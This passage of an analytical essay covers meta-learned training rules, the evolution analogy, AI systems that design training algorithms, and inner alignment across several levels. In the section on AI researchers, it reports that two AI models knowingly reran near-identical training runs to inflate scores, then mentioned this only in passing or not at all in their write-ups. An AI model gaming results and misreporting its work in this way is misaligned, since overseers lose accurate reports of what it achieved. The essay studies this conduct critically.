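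| Prefrontal learning (a hypothesis) | Patterns of neural activity | Recent actions and their results | Within a few trials |

### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

On the standard account, dopamine release reflects the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Q-learning uses the same kind of error to correct its estimates. The dopamine then changes the neural connections that produced the animal's recent action, so that rewarded actions become more likely.

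Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper begins with two findings that fit this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option, as if the region ran a learning algorithm of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge that simple reward learning would not supply. In one experiment, a monkey had to look at a target on the left or the right. Only one side earned juice, and the experimenters occasionally switched sides. Once the monkey discovered the switch on one side, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the target on the other side, before the monkey had tried it again.

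The hypothesis assumes that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper areas connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about the animal's actions and rewards, that dopamine adjusts the network's connections by simple reward learning, and that the animal faces a series of related tasks. Artificial networks learned to solve bandit tasks under much the same conditions, so Wang and colleagues argue that the prefrontal network should also come to run a second learning algorithm in its activity.

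They trained an artificial network on versions of published experiments, fixed its weights, and compared it with the animals and people in those studies. The network reproduced the juice result because it had learned that the two sides switch together, and its estimate of future reward helps determine the prediction error. In the two-step task that separates planners from simple reward learners, a planner's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors, while a simple learner's accounted for almost none.

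Another simulation copied an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey chose six times between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and then two new objects replaced them. After long practice, monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object hid the food. The network learned to do the same, but only 14 of 50 training runs reached the best performance, and Wang and colleagues used those 14 for the learning curves they compared with the monkeys'.

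The last simulation concerned dopamine's role. When experimenters blocked dopamine activity as food arrived from one lever, animals came to choose that lever less often. The standard explanation is that, without the dopamine, some connections were not strengthened. Wang and colleagues produced a similar shift in choices by altering the prediction error that the network received as an input, with every weight fixed. Dopamine could therefore both train the connections over the long run and carry information to the prefrontal network about how the latest action turned out.

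These simulations show that the hypothesis can explain a wide range of findings, but not that it is correct. Wang and colleagues looked for qualitative resemblance instead of fitting the data closely, and mostly treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. Other researchers explain the juice result by proposing that the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents which side is currently rewarded and passes this to the dopamine system. The hypothesis does make risky predictions. Disrupting dopamine during early training should keep planning-like behavior from developing, and disabling the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting the task's structure.

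Later research has looked for this kind of learning in animals. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, attribute it to one part of the prefrontal cortex. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded activity in another part as four rats learned an unusual rule. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two places that sometimes gave rewards. If a rat kept going back and forth within a patch, the chance of reward there fell, and it recovered only after the rat had visited another patch.

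At first, the rats tended to stay until the rewards ran out. Over about 9,500 trials each, they learned to leave the best patch for a brief visit elsewhere and then return, often even if the visit elsewhere had earned a reward. On average, individual neurons tracked value about as strongly as before, but the pattern of activity across the population changed. Early in training, getting a reward and missing one shifted the activity in nearly opposite directions. Later, both shifted it towards leaving the patch, which makes sense once a rat knows that every visit depletes the patch. The activity also reset on the way to a new patch, before the rat could find out whether there was a reward.

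As the hypothesis predicts, long experience changed how the prefrontal cortex responded to each result. But recordings alone can't show that dopamine caused the change. They also can't show that the fast learning happened only in neural activity, because a rat's connections, unlike the simulated weights, can change at any time.

### How learning changes what evolution finds

Learning can also influence natural selection. Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned, but their ability to learn can affect which genes spread. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

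In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the effect in the title with a model that Frank uses as an example of non-heritable learning. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which can fix it correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave a switch that the organism sets by learning. The organism learns by trying random settings until the network works.

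*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation as having 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials in its lifetime. At the start, half of the genes leave a switch to be set by learning, a quarter set it correctly and a quarter set it incorrectly. Organisms that find the working network earlier are more likely to become parents.

Without learning, an organism with random genes has about one chance in a million, so a generation of 1,000 would contain a success about 0.1% of the time. With learning, an organism needs only to have no wrong genes, which happens with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so the first generation contains about three such organisms. If one of them has $k$ switches, its chance of success within its lifetime is

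$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)^{1000}$$

The chance of success is 62% with ten switches and 11% with thirteen, a typical number at the start. Averaged over all the possibilities, the first generation has about a 43% chance of containing at least one success. An organism with fewer switches usually succeeds sooner, so selection can then reward partial progress.

Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's search never solved the problem. Even if a perfect organism had appeared, mating would probably have broken up its genes. A child that inherited ten genes from a partner with random genes would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

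With learning, the wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. After that, the shares stayed roughly steady, with around 55% of the genes fixing a correct connection and 45% leaving a switch. Hinton and Nowlan argue that selection only weakly favors removing the last few switches, because an organism can set them in a few trials. That is true of two or three switches, but 45% of 20 is nine. An organism with nine needs 512 trials on average and fails in about one lifetime in seven, so selection should still favor having fewer. Some switches may have persisted because the first successful organisms left so many descendants that those switches spread to everyone, leaving no correct gene at those positions to select.

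The effect doesn't depend on sophisticated learning. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that Hinton and Nowlan used random search rather than learning as such. Houghton removed even the random search, and counted a group of four organisms as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. Individuals started with about six correct genes, and the average rose quickly to 16. In both models, partial solutions gain value they would not have had alone.

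However, Hinton and Nowlan's model assumes that the organism can recognize when it has found the right network. They point out in a footnote that this ability must have evolved first. Without it, the organism couldn't learn from random trials. Natural selection therefore has to supply a criterion for success as well as a way of changing connections, and in an animal, rewards are part of that criterion.

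### Evolving the rule itself

Hinton and Nowlan chose the learning procedure by hand. The philosopher David Chalmers evolved one instead. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used small networks that had between two and seven inputs, one output and no hidden layers. The plasticity rule changes each connection according to its input $a$, the network's output $o$, the correct output $t$ and the current weight $w$:

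$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10}\, ot)$$

A string of 35 bits sets the eleven numbers $k_0$ to $k_{10}$. Chalmers scored each rule by using it to train networks with random starting weights on 20 simple classification tasks, with ten passes through each task's examples, and measuring their final accuracy. A score of 50% meant the networks had learned nothing. The program used a population of 40 strings, made more copies of the higher-scoring ones, and then recombined and occasionally mutated the copies.

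The rules in the first generation scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%. In about a fifth of all runs, the process arrived at a rule that engineers already knew as the delta rule, for example in the form

$$\Delta w = 4a(t - o)$$

If the input is 1, the correct output is 1 and the network outputs 0.7, the evolved rule raises the weight by 1.2. For networks like these, this is exactly a step of gradient descent on cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. Selection among random strings produced gradient descent after testing at most 40,000 strings out of about 34 billion. Chalmers made this easier by choosing a formula that could express the delta rule, and he acknowledged that he could be accused of using prior knowledge.

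How well the evolved rules learned new tasks depended on the variety of tasks they had evolved on. Rules that evolved on 20 tasks scored 91.9% on ten new ones, almost as high as on the original 20. Rules that evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on others. About ten tasks were enough to produce general rules. Chalmers suggests that a rule evolved on a single task is better described as a program for developing one innate ability than as a way of learning. Variety plays a similar role in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

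Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL and Celo2 apply Chalmers's approach on a much larger scale, mostly with meta-gradients instead of selection. DiscoRL's rules also benefited from a variety of training environments.

### The argument from precedent

The brain supports an argument about learned rules in general:

1. Evolution is not an agent.
2. Evolution produced the brain's learning rules.
3. Those rules produced agents.
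4. So agency can arise below a learned rule, with no agent above it.

One case can show that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens. It also doesn't show that the rule is an agent. A plasticity rule that strengthens a connection after a burst of dopamine seems no more like an agent than the Adam optimizer does. But if the prefrontal hypothesis is right, the brain also contains a learning algorithm that was produced by another learning process and helps choose the animal's actions. The learning process would then be hard to separate from the agent.

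Premise (2) is the least controversial. Chalmers's experiment shows on a small scale how selection can produce a learning rule, starting from a population that can't learn. Premise (3) is more complicated, because the rules produced agents only in combination with innate rewards, innate wiring, a body and an environment. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism born with all 20 connections correct behaves just like one that had to learn some of them. A defender could therefore argue that an animal's agency is partly innate, and that learning only refines it.

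Butlin's account gives learning a larger role, because dopamine-driven learning seems to be the kind that turns outputs into actions. Learning also helps an animal pass the causal test.

### What people want and what selects their genes

If natural selection is an outer loop, its nearest equivalent to a meta-objective is genetic fitness, or roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on. People generally don't pursue this. For most of history, nobody had the concept of a gene, so nobody could aim to spread one. When contraception let people have sex without having children, they didn't compensate by finding other ways to pass on as many genes as possible. Someone with that goal would be eager to donate to a sperm bank. Most people want things that helped their ancestors to reproduce, such as food, sex and company, along with goals they pick up during their lives.

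People who discuss AI safety online often treat the mismatch between what humans want and what selection favors as the best-known failure of inner alignment. One objection is that fitness isn't a fixed objective like a loss function, because what counts as fit depends on the environment and on other organisms. That is true, but it also applies to rewards in games between several learners. Humans can want something different from what selection favors even if what it favors changes over time.

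A more serious objection is that the comparison matches up the wrong processes. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm from the outer algorithm that edits it. For the brain, the outer algorithm was natural selection, and the inner one is the learning algorithm that the brain runs. Evolution therefore specified a learner and some rewards rather than a finished mind, and much of what an adult wants comes from experience.

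This suggests a different comparison, in which evolution corresponds to the programmers and learning within a lifetime corresponds to training. A fondness for sugary drinks would then be like the behavior of a system whose designers chose a reward that worked in the situations they had in mind. The main failure would be in the choice of reward, rather than in a learner pursuing something other than that reward.

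The programmers are a better match for evolution when engineers use a hand-written learning rule such as Adam, and the outer loop is a better match when they meta-train the rule. Byrnes expected people to write the learning algorithm of a future human-level AI by hand, because they had written every well-known learning algorithm that way. DiscoRL has weakened that reason by finding competitive rules automatically.

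Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a different reason for doubting the precedent. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its alignment doesn't keep up with. Some people expect one because human abilities grew so quickly compared with the pace of evolution. Pope argues that each human brain starts from scratch and takes billions of learning steps before natural selection takes one, and that death then deletes almost everything it has learned. Once people could pass knowledge on through culture, each generation could build on the last, and progress sped up enormously. Pope says that engineers don't train AI systems in this way.

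That is right for ordinary training, but meta-training an update rule does resemble the process Pope describes, since the program usually discards each trained network and keeps only the rule. The difference in scale is still very large, because Andrychowicz and colleagues took 20 inner steps for every outer one, not billions. Pope's objection is also about how fast abilities grow, which doesn't affect the argument from precedent, because agents could arise below a learned rule whether their abilities grew suddenly or slowly.

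### A learner under lifelong correction

Another difference is that an animal's rewards keep correcting it throughout its life. This is why Byrnes prefers to call the brain a "steered optimizer" instead of a mesa-optimizer. Someone who gets food poisoning from oysters may find them disgusting for years. A network with frozen weights that was trained to seek oysters would keep seeking them, unless it had also learned to react to such events through its activations.

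The precedent is therefore stronger for systems that keep learning than for frozen ones. An animal has both kinds of learning available at once, but Wang and colleagues fixed their network's weights for testing, which removed the correction that a living brain would keep receiving.

Lifelong correction has limits because it depends on rewards rather than fitness. A sweet drink is rewarding whether or not the person needs the sugar, so further experience won't necessarily teach them to want less of it. A person can also learn to trigger the reward circuits more directly with drugs. Correction keeps a learner's behavior directed at rewards, which helps its genes spread only if those rewards still go with survival and reproduction.

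### Which part of the nest is the agent

Biologists often write as if organisms, genes or evolution itself had goals, even though premise (1), that evolution is not an agent, looks obvious. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines this practice as modeling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called it a trap because people who start thinking this way find it hard to stop, even if they meant it as a metaphor. Daniel Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had no examples of biologists it had seriously misled.

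Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two forms of the practice. Type 1 treats the products of evolution, such as organisms, as agents. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent, as when a documentary says mother nature chooses the best traits. Okasha considers type 1 often justified and type 2 mostly misleading. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees, because type 2 has encouraged the idea that selection works towards a goal. Veit also notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2.

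In Chalmers's single-task runs, selection only kept whatever learning rules scored well on one task. Nothing in the process represented the tasks a rule might later be used on. It would therefore be a mistake, though a natural one, to say that selection was trying to make a good learner and failed.

But the causal test is less favorable to premise (1). If snow stopped falling where white hares live, selection would probably make later generations brown, and if color no longer affected survival, selection would stop favoring either color. So a lineage of hares together with natural selection seems to pass the test, much as a thermostat does together with its designer. Anyone who accepts that result should reject premise (1). The conclusion would then have to drop the words "with no agent above it", although agency could still arise below a learned rule. Keeping the premise would take a stricter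 definition of an agent, such as one that requires beliefs about the results of its actions.

Okasha argues for treating organisms as agents because they have three features, which Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* describes as goal-directed behavior, flexible responses to the environment, and traits that evolved because they increased fitness. Genes have only the third. Okasha also requires unity of purpose, meaning that a thing's traits evolved because they all contribute to a single overall goal. In biology that goal is fitness, which is a goal only in an extended sense, so a cactus can meet the condition without wanting anything, as can a person who wants to remain childless.

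By this standard, the agent is the whole animal. Even if its dopamine system and prefrontal cortex each run a learning algorithm, they would normally count as parts of that agent, because they evolved to serve the same organism. Okasha looks for agents below the level of the organism only when its parts have conflicting purposes. In some flowering plants, for example, mitochondrial genes make the male parts sterile. This helps those genes because they pass to offspring through the female line, so biologists can treat male sterility as the genes' goal but not the plant's.

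Wilson doubts that such cases force anyone to change levels. One could equally say that the plant tolerates some machinery that works against it, and people remain agents despite much inner conflict. Suppose someone plans to give up a drug while their dopamine system keeps strengthening the habit of taking it. If agency requires complete unity of purpose, that person has stopped being an agent or has become two. Wilson suggests that unity comes in degrees, in which case the person is still one agent, though less unified than before the habit formed.

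## AI systems that design training algorithms

A person who designs a training algorithm usually has a goal, whereas nobody chose the brain's learning rules to produce a particular kind of mind. The Muon optimizer, for example, came out of research on training a small language model faster, and it cut the training time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. If its designer counts as part of the training process, that process includes an agent. The two-level picture leaves designers out because it treats the algorithm alone as the base optimizer. AI systems now do some of the designing, and they are harder to leave out because they are themselves products of training.

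An AI system can play at least three roles in designing a training algorithm. As a proposer, it suggests changes to the algorithm, and a fixed program decides which ones to keep. As a researcher, it forms hypotheses, runs experiments and chooses a method. As a goal-setter, it decides what the next system's training should aim for.

### Proposers inside a fixed search

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) set out to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard way of computing strategies for poker and other games with hidden information. CFR plays a game against itself many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the strategy CFR was using. The next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets,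 so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and zero. At the end, CFR outputs an average of its strategies.

Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, to let a language model rewrite how the regrets add up, how they become probabilities, and how much each strategy counts in the average. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program, favoring those with high scores, and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to edit its code to reduce exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply. AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program for 1,000 iterations on each of four small games and records the result.

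The best program the search found, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with seven human-designed algorithms. Its most important feature is that it leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. Without this, exploitability on the 14 games not used in the search was typically about 100 times as high. The search scored runs of 1,000 iterations, so the 500-iteration cutoff would presumably have to change for much shorter runs.

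When Li and colleagues reduced the algorithm to its three core features, exploitability typically rose about sixfold on the four games used in the search but fell by about a quarter on the others. The features they removed had mostly suited those four games. People set the project's objective and also worked out afterwards which parts of the discovery were worth keeping.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had language models rewrite entire update rules. Each candidate rule is code that computes a loss, which Adam uses to train a policy network of fixed size. The language model either rewrites one part of a rule or combines two. Its instructions forbid bootstrapping and other standard techniques, to push it towards less familiar rules.

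Testing a candidate means training 25 networks, five in each of five environments. The candidate's fitness is the average of the best scores those networks reach, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If its fitness is at least the current population's average, the candidate replaces one of the worst members. Ten generations took about 300 hours on four GPUs.

After further tuning, one of the two best rules scored 248 on a simulated swimming task, against 95 for PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm. On a walking task it scored 1,604, against 4,595 for SAC, another hand-written algorithm. Neither task had been part of the search. Networks trained with the new rules often reached a high score and then lost it before training ended. Fitness counted only the best score at any point, so the search did not select for rules whose networks kept their high scores. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge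 that the rules recombine known mechanisms rather than introducing fundamentally new ones.

### How much the proposer contributes

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms proposed by a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with algorithms produced by other methods. Other methods included meta-training a neural network to act as the algorithm, and distilling that network into either a second network that imitates it or a short formula.

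The language model's results depended heavily on the task. When replacing the part of PPO that penalizes large policy changes, its proposals did worse than the neural rules in the meta-training environments but best in new ones. The proposals stayed close to PPO, which already works in many settings. For a simple optimizer that receives only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients, the language model did best in both kinds of environment. It failed badly on OPEN, a more complicated optimizer whose inputs also include how inactive a unit is and how deep in the network a parameter lies. Despite explanations of these inputs, the model could not use them well, and many of its proposals produced errors.

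In a later test, Goldie and colleagues started the language model from Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The best optimizer it proposed was very similar to Adam, but it outperformed the neural version of OPEN in unfamiliar environments, helped by a learning rate tuned for each environment. They left the language model out of their tests of Learned Policy Gradient because no suitable published algorithm existed for it to start from. They also meta-trained each algorithm only once. o3-mini is far behind current models, so its trouble with OPEN is weak evidence about what a language model could do today.

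The small number of candidates such a search needs may be a more lasting finding. Language-model searches generally test tens of algorithms, whereas the automated search that found Lion tested 30,000 in a single run. Picking the best of 32 candidates halves the field five times, compared with about fifteen times for 30,000. If both searches end with something equally good, the smaller one must have generated much better candidates. Some of that quality comes from the starting algorithm and the rest from the language model, which therefore contributes much more than random mutation does in an ordinary evolutionary search.

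Unlike the neural update rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro also received its objective in words, but it did not control which programs were kept, which games counted or when the search stopped. A newer project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), keeps the same division of labor. It evolves general search procedures alongside knowledge of particular games. This knowledge serves mainly as a changing set of tests for the procedures. The researchers chose general procedures as the goal in advance.

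### AI researchers

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarize an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested AI models on the whole research process, including deciding what to try and when a result is good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

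Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from Sol reusing existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the ones that scored highest by luck. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

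Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These models evidently had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew, as well as coming up with new ones.

These models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and chose methods, so they acted as researchers, though not very good ones. The sample is small, with one method and a handful of models, but the test covers more of a researcher's work than most tests do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

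AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The results were easy to check, and the study compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

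Google DeepMind has made two statements about its own progress that seem to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

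Timing may explain some of the difference, because the lab released further models after Argon. The statements are also about different things. If coding takes a quarter of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by only about 30%. AI could therefore contribute a lot to one part of the work while the whole process changed much less. Neither statement shows that an AI system chose the training method for a Gemini model.

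Outside evidence is hard to get. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Choosing what a successor is trained towards

An AI system can carry out a training run without choosing its objectives. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if that is accurate, OpenAI's staff may have chosen the objectives that Sol used.

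The evidence is better for a limited version of this role. Sygkounas and colleagues built on REvolve, an earlier system in which language models write reward functions and so help set the base objective. REvolve then uses evolutionary search to select which reward functions survive.

Something similar happened with the update rules, each of which includes a loss that a language model wrote. One of the two best rules trains its policy partly on measures of "desirability" and "controllability". The search scored that rule only on the rewards its networks collected, so these measures survived because they increased those rewards, or at least did not reduce them too much. The policy's base objective therefore differs from the meta-objective by including measures that a language model wrote.

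A model that writes a training objective is choosing its successor's goals in the full sense only if it predicts what a network trained on that objective would pursue and picks the objective for that reason. This model may instead have added the controllability term because similar terms appear in published algorithms.

### Two designers with the same brief

Gradient descent cannot select a network for its goals, because its inputs contain nothing about what the finished network will try to achieve. In the earlier maze example, it does not distinguish a network that seeks doors from one that seeks red things if the loss and its slope are the same for both. A designer could prefer one and choose a training method that tends to produce it.

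In a thought experiment, two designers are each asked for a training method whose networks solve at least 95% of the mazes. Method A produces networks that solve 98% and seek doors. Method B produces networks that solve 97% and seek red things. Both designers know this, but one wants a successor that seeks doors and the other wants one that seeks red things. If the first picks A and the second picks B, their own goals have influenced the choice, because they had the same brief and both methods satisfy it.

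An AI system that designs training algorithms can accept an assigned objective and still have a different one of its own, which an experiment can vary. No equivalent experiment is possible for gradient descent, because its only objective is the loss, and giving it a different objective means changing the loss. The same is true of the fixed part of an evolutionary search, whose only objective is the fitness function.

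Different choices alone are not enough to pass the test, however. Sygkounas and colleagues gave two models the same brief. Searches with GPT-5.2 ended with fitness between 0.65 and 0.69, while those with Claude 4.5 Opus ended between 0.37 and 0.47. The gap probably reflects how well each model handled the task, since both were given the same goal. A fair test would use the same model for both designers and change only its goal.

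Even then, a system could pass without representing anything about its successor. Metz and colleagues' two learned optimizers from 2018 had different meta-objectives. They produce different networks when given the same new problem, but neither seems to predict what those networks will do.

The experiment therefore needs a second stage, which applies Kenton and colleagues' test to the choice of a training method. In this stage, a change in the mazes reverses the effects of the two methods, so that A now produces networks that seek red things and B produces networks that seek doors. The designers learn of the change and choose again. If they first chose a method because of what their successors would seek, they should now swap methods. Metz and colleagues' frozen rules would stay the same. If both methods came to produce identical networks, the designers' goals should no longer affect their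 choice.

The brief also has to leave the designers some choice. If it asked for the highest-scoring method and somebody checked, both designers would have to submit A, whatever their goals. Identical submissions therefore don't show that two designers have the same goals.

A fixed search also limits how much the proposer's preferences can affect the result, but it can choose only among the candidates it receives. Suppose the proposer prefers B, and each of its proposals has a 5% chance of being A. In a search with 240 proposals, the number one of Sygkounas and colleagues' populations received over ten generations, the chance that A never appears is about 5 in a million, if the proposals are independent. With 20 proposals, it is 36%. The proposer's preferences can therefore matter most in small searches, and one of the main reasons to use a language model is that it needs few candidates.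 A longer search won't help if the proposer never suggests A.

Current models show some of the abilities that this test requires. In Epoch AI's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 foresaw how their reruns would affect their scores and went ahead, although the brief asked for a better training method. That looks like acting for the sake of a consequence, which is agency in the sense used so far, but Owen and Bye caution that it could reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The consequence they foresaw was a higher score for the method, and the experiment provides no evidence that either model cared what the resulting network would pursue.

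### The rule that the designer leaves behind

A defender of the two-level picture can reply that the algorithm is still a mere rule, whoever wrote it. The reduced version of VAD-CFR would run the same way if a person had written the same code. On this view, the line between process and agent has moved but still exists. It now separates the designer from the algorithm, as it separates the designer of a bottle cap from the cap.

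This reply is right when the designer hands over an algorithm and takes no further part. The algorithm's behavior on a new problem can then be predicted from its code, without considering the designer's goals. But the reply preserves less of the two-level picture than it seems to, because there is now an agent above the training process, a case that Hubinger and colleagues set aside in 2019.

The reply is weaker when the AI designer stays involved during training. Suppose an AI researcher checks a ten-day training run every hour. It can lower the learning rate, return to an earlier version of the network or change the data, so it has 240 chances to alter the outcome. Adam still computes each parameter change, but predicting the final network now also requires knowing what the researcher is trying to produce. Unlike Adam, a competent researcher would notice and fix a programming error that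 reversed the updates. By the causal test, the training process would then be an agent, even without counting the network it trains.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. The report doesn't establish that the agents make decisions of this kind during training, but it suggests that the case may soon stop being hypothetical.

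Even in the ten-day run, the researcher and the update rule are separate programs, and either could be replaced without the other. The line between agent and algorithm can still be drawn, but it now falls inside the training process instead of at its edge. It would be much harder to draw if a network chose its own parameter changes directly, with no separate algorithm in between. SDPO goes only part of the way toward this, because the model helps to teach itself but an ordinary update rule still computes the new weights.

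## Inner alignment when there are more than two levels

Every process that shapes a network, whether a learned rule or an AI researcher adjusting a training run, adds a place where the network's behavior can diverge from what people wanted. The usual vocabulary covers two such places, with the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment." Hubinger and colleagues use the second term for the problem of matching the base objective to the designers' intentions.

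In one maze example, a network earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in its training mazes is red. The network then faces mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If it goes to the blue doors, it has learned the objective that its designers rewarded. If it goes to the red objects just as skillfully, outer alignment held, because the reward was right, but inner alignment failed. If it wandered around and reached neither, it would have lost ability, and its behavior would reveal little about its goal.

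### Four items and three gaps

Suppose that the designers want a robot that can find its way out of any building, and that they meta-train an update rule, similar to Learned Policy Gradient, to produce the robot's policy. The example now has four items:

- what the designers want, which is a robot that leaves the building;
- the meta-objective, which counts how often learners reach a door after the rule has trained them;
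- the rule's targets, which are the changes in behavior towards which it moves each learner;
- the goal of the finished policy.

The specification gap is the difference between what the designers want and the meta-objective. The teaching gap is the difference between the meta-objective and the rule's targets, and the learning gap is the difference between those targets and the policy's goal. Any one of these gaps can occur without the other two.

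A specification failure occurs if the meta-objective counts closet doors as doors. The robot then walks into a closet even though everything below the meta-objective works as it should, since the rule moves learners towards doors and the resulting policies seek doors. The original example is a learning failure. The rule correctly favors moves that lead to doors, but the learner encounters only red doors and comes to seek red things.

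The teaching gap has no counterpart in the two-level account. A rule like Learned Policy Gradient receives no image of the maze, so it couldn't confuse doors with red things, but it could confuse reaching a door with ending an episode. Take a simplified rule that gives the end of each episode a credit of

$$\alpha r + \beta e$$

where $r$ is the reward, $e$ is 1 if the episode has ended, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rule's trained parameters. The rule discounts the credit by a factor of 0.9 for every step it takes to get there, and moves the learner towards the actions with the most credit.

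If every episode in meta-training ends at a door, $r$ and $e$ are always equal, so only the sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ affects what learners learn, and the meta-gradient is the same for both. If both start at zero, they grow together, perhaps to 0.5 each. The designers then freeze the rule and use it to train a learner in mazes that also contain pits, which end the episode without a reward. A pit two steps away gets a credit of $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$, and a door ten steps away gets $0.9^{10} = 0.35$, so the rule trains the learner to jump into the pit. The designers chose the right meta-objective, and the policy pursues exactly what the rule taught it.

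One failure can also hide another. Suppose the meta-objective counts closets as exits and the policy has learned to seek red things, but the building where the robot works has red exits and green closets. The robot leaves by the exits, as its designers wanted. If they retrained it on doors of every color, they would close the gap between the policy's goal and the meta-objective, and the robot would start going into closets.

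Researchers have seen specification and learning failures in real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers, which it calls goal misspecification. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location, which the report calls goal misgeneralization. The pit-seeking robot would also be a case of misgeneralization, but the fault would be in the rule, so if researchers corrected only the policy, the rule could still produce the same fault in the next learner.

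### When learning continues in use

Hubinger and colleagues' account of inner alignment relies on the premise that, once training is over, a learned system's direct output "no longer depends on the base objective". For example, if a policy is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes and then frozen, changing that reward would have no effect on the policy, because its behavior in new mazes depends on its own goal.

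The premise fails if the rule keeps updating the policy in use. For example, the red-seeking robot might keep an estimate of the reward from each kind of object, starting at 1 for red objects and 0 for blue doors, and each visit might move that object's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. After seven visits to each, the estimates are 0.48 for red objects and 0.52 for blue doors, and the robot begins to prefer the doors. The reward is still shaping the robot's behavior, and here continued learning closes the learning gap, provided the robot sometimes tries the blue doors.

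The same arrangement exposes the robot to errors in the rule. A policy that learned to seek doors in mazes without pits would keep seeking doors if its designers froze it, but if the pit-favoring rule kept running, the policy could learn to seek pits the first time it worked somewhere with pits. The correction that animals receive throughout their lives has the same weakness.

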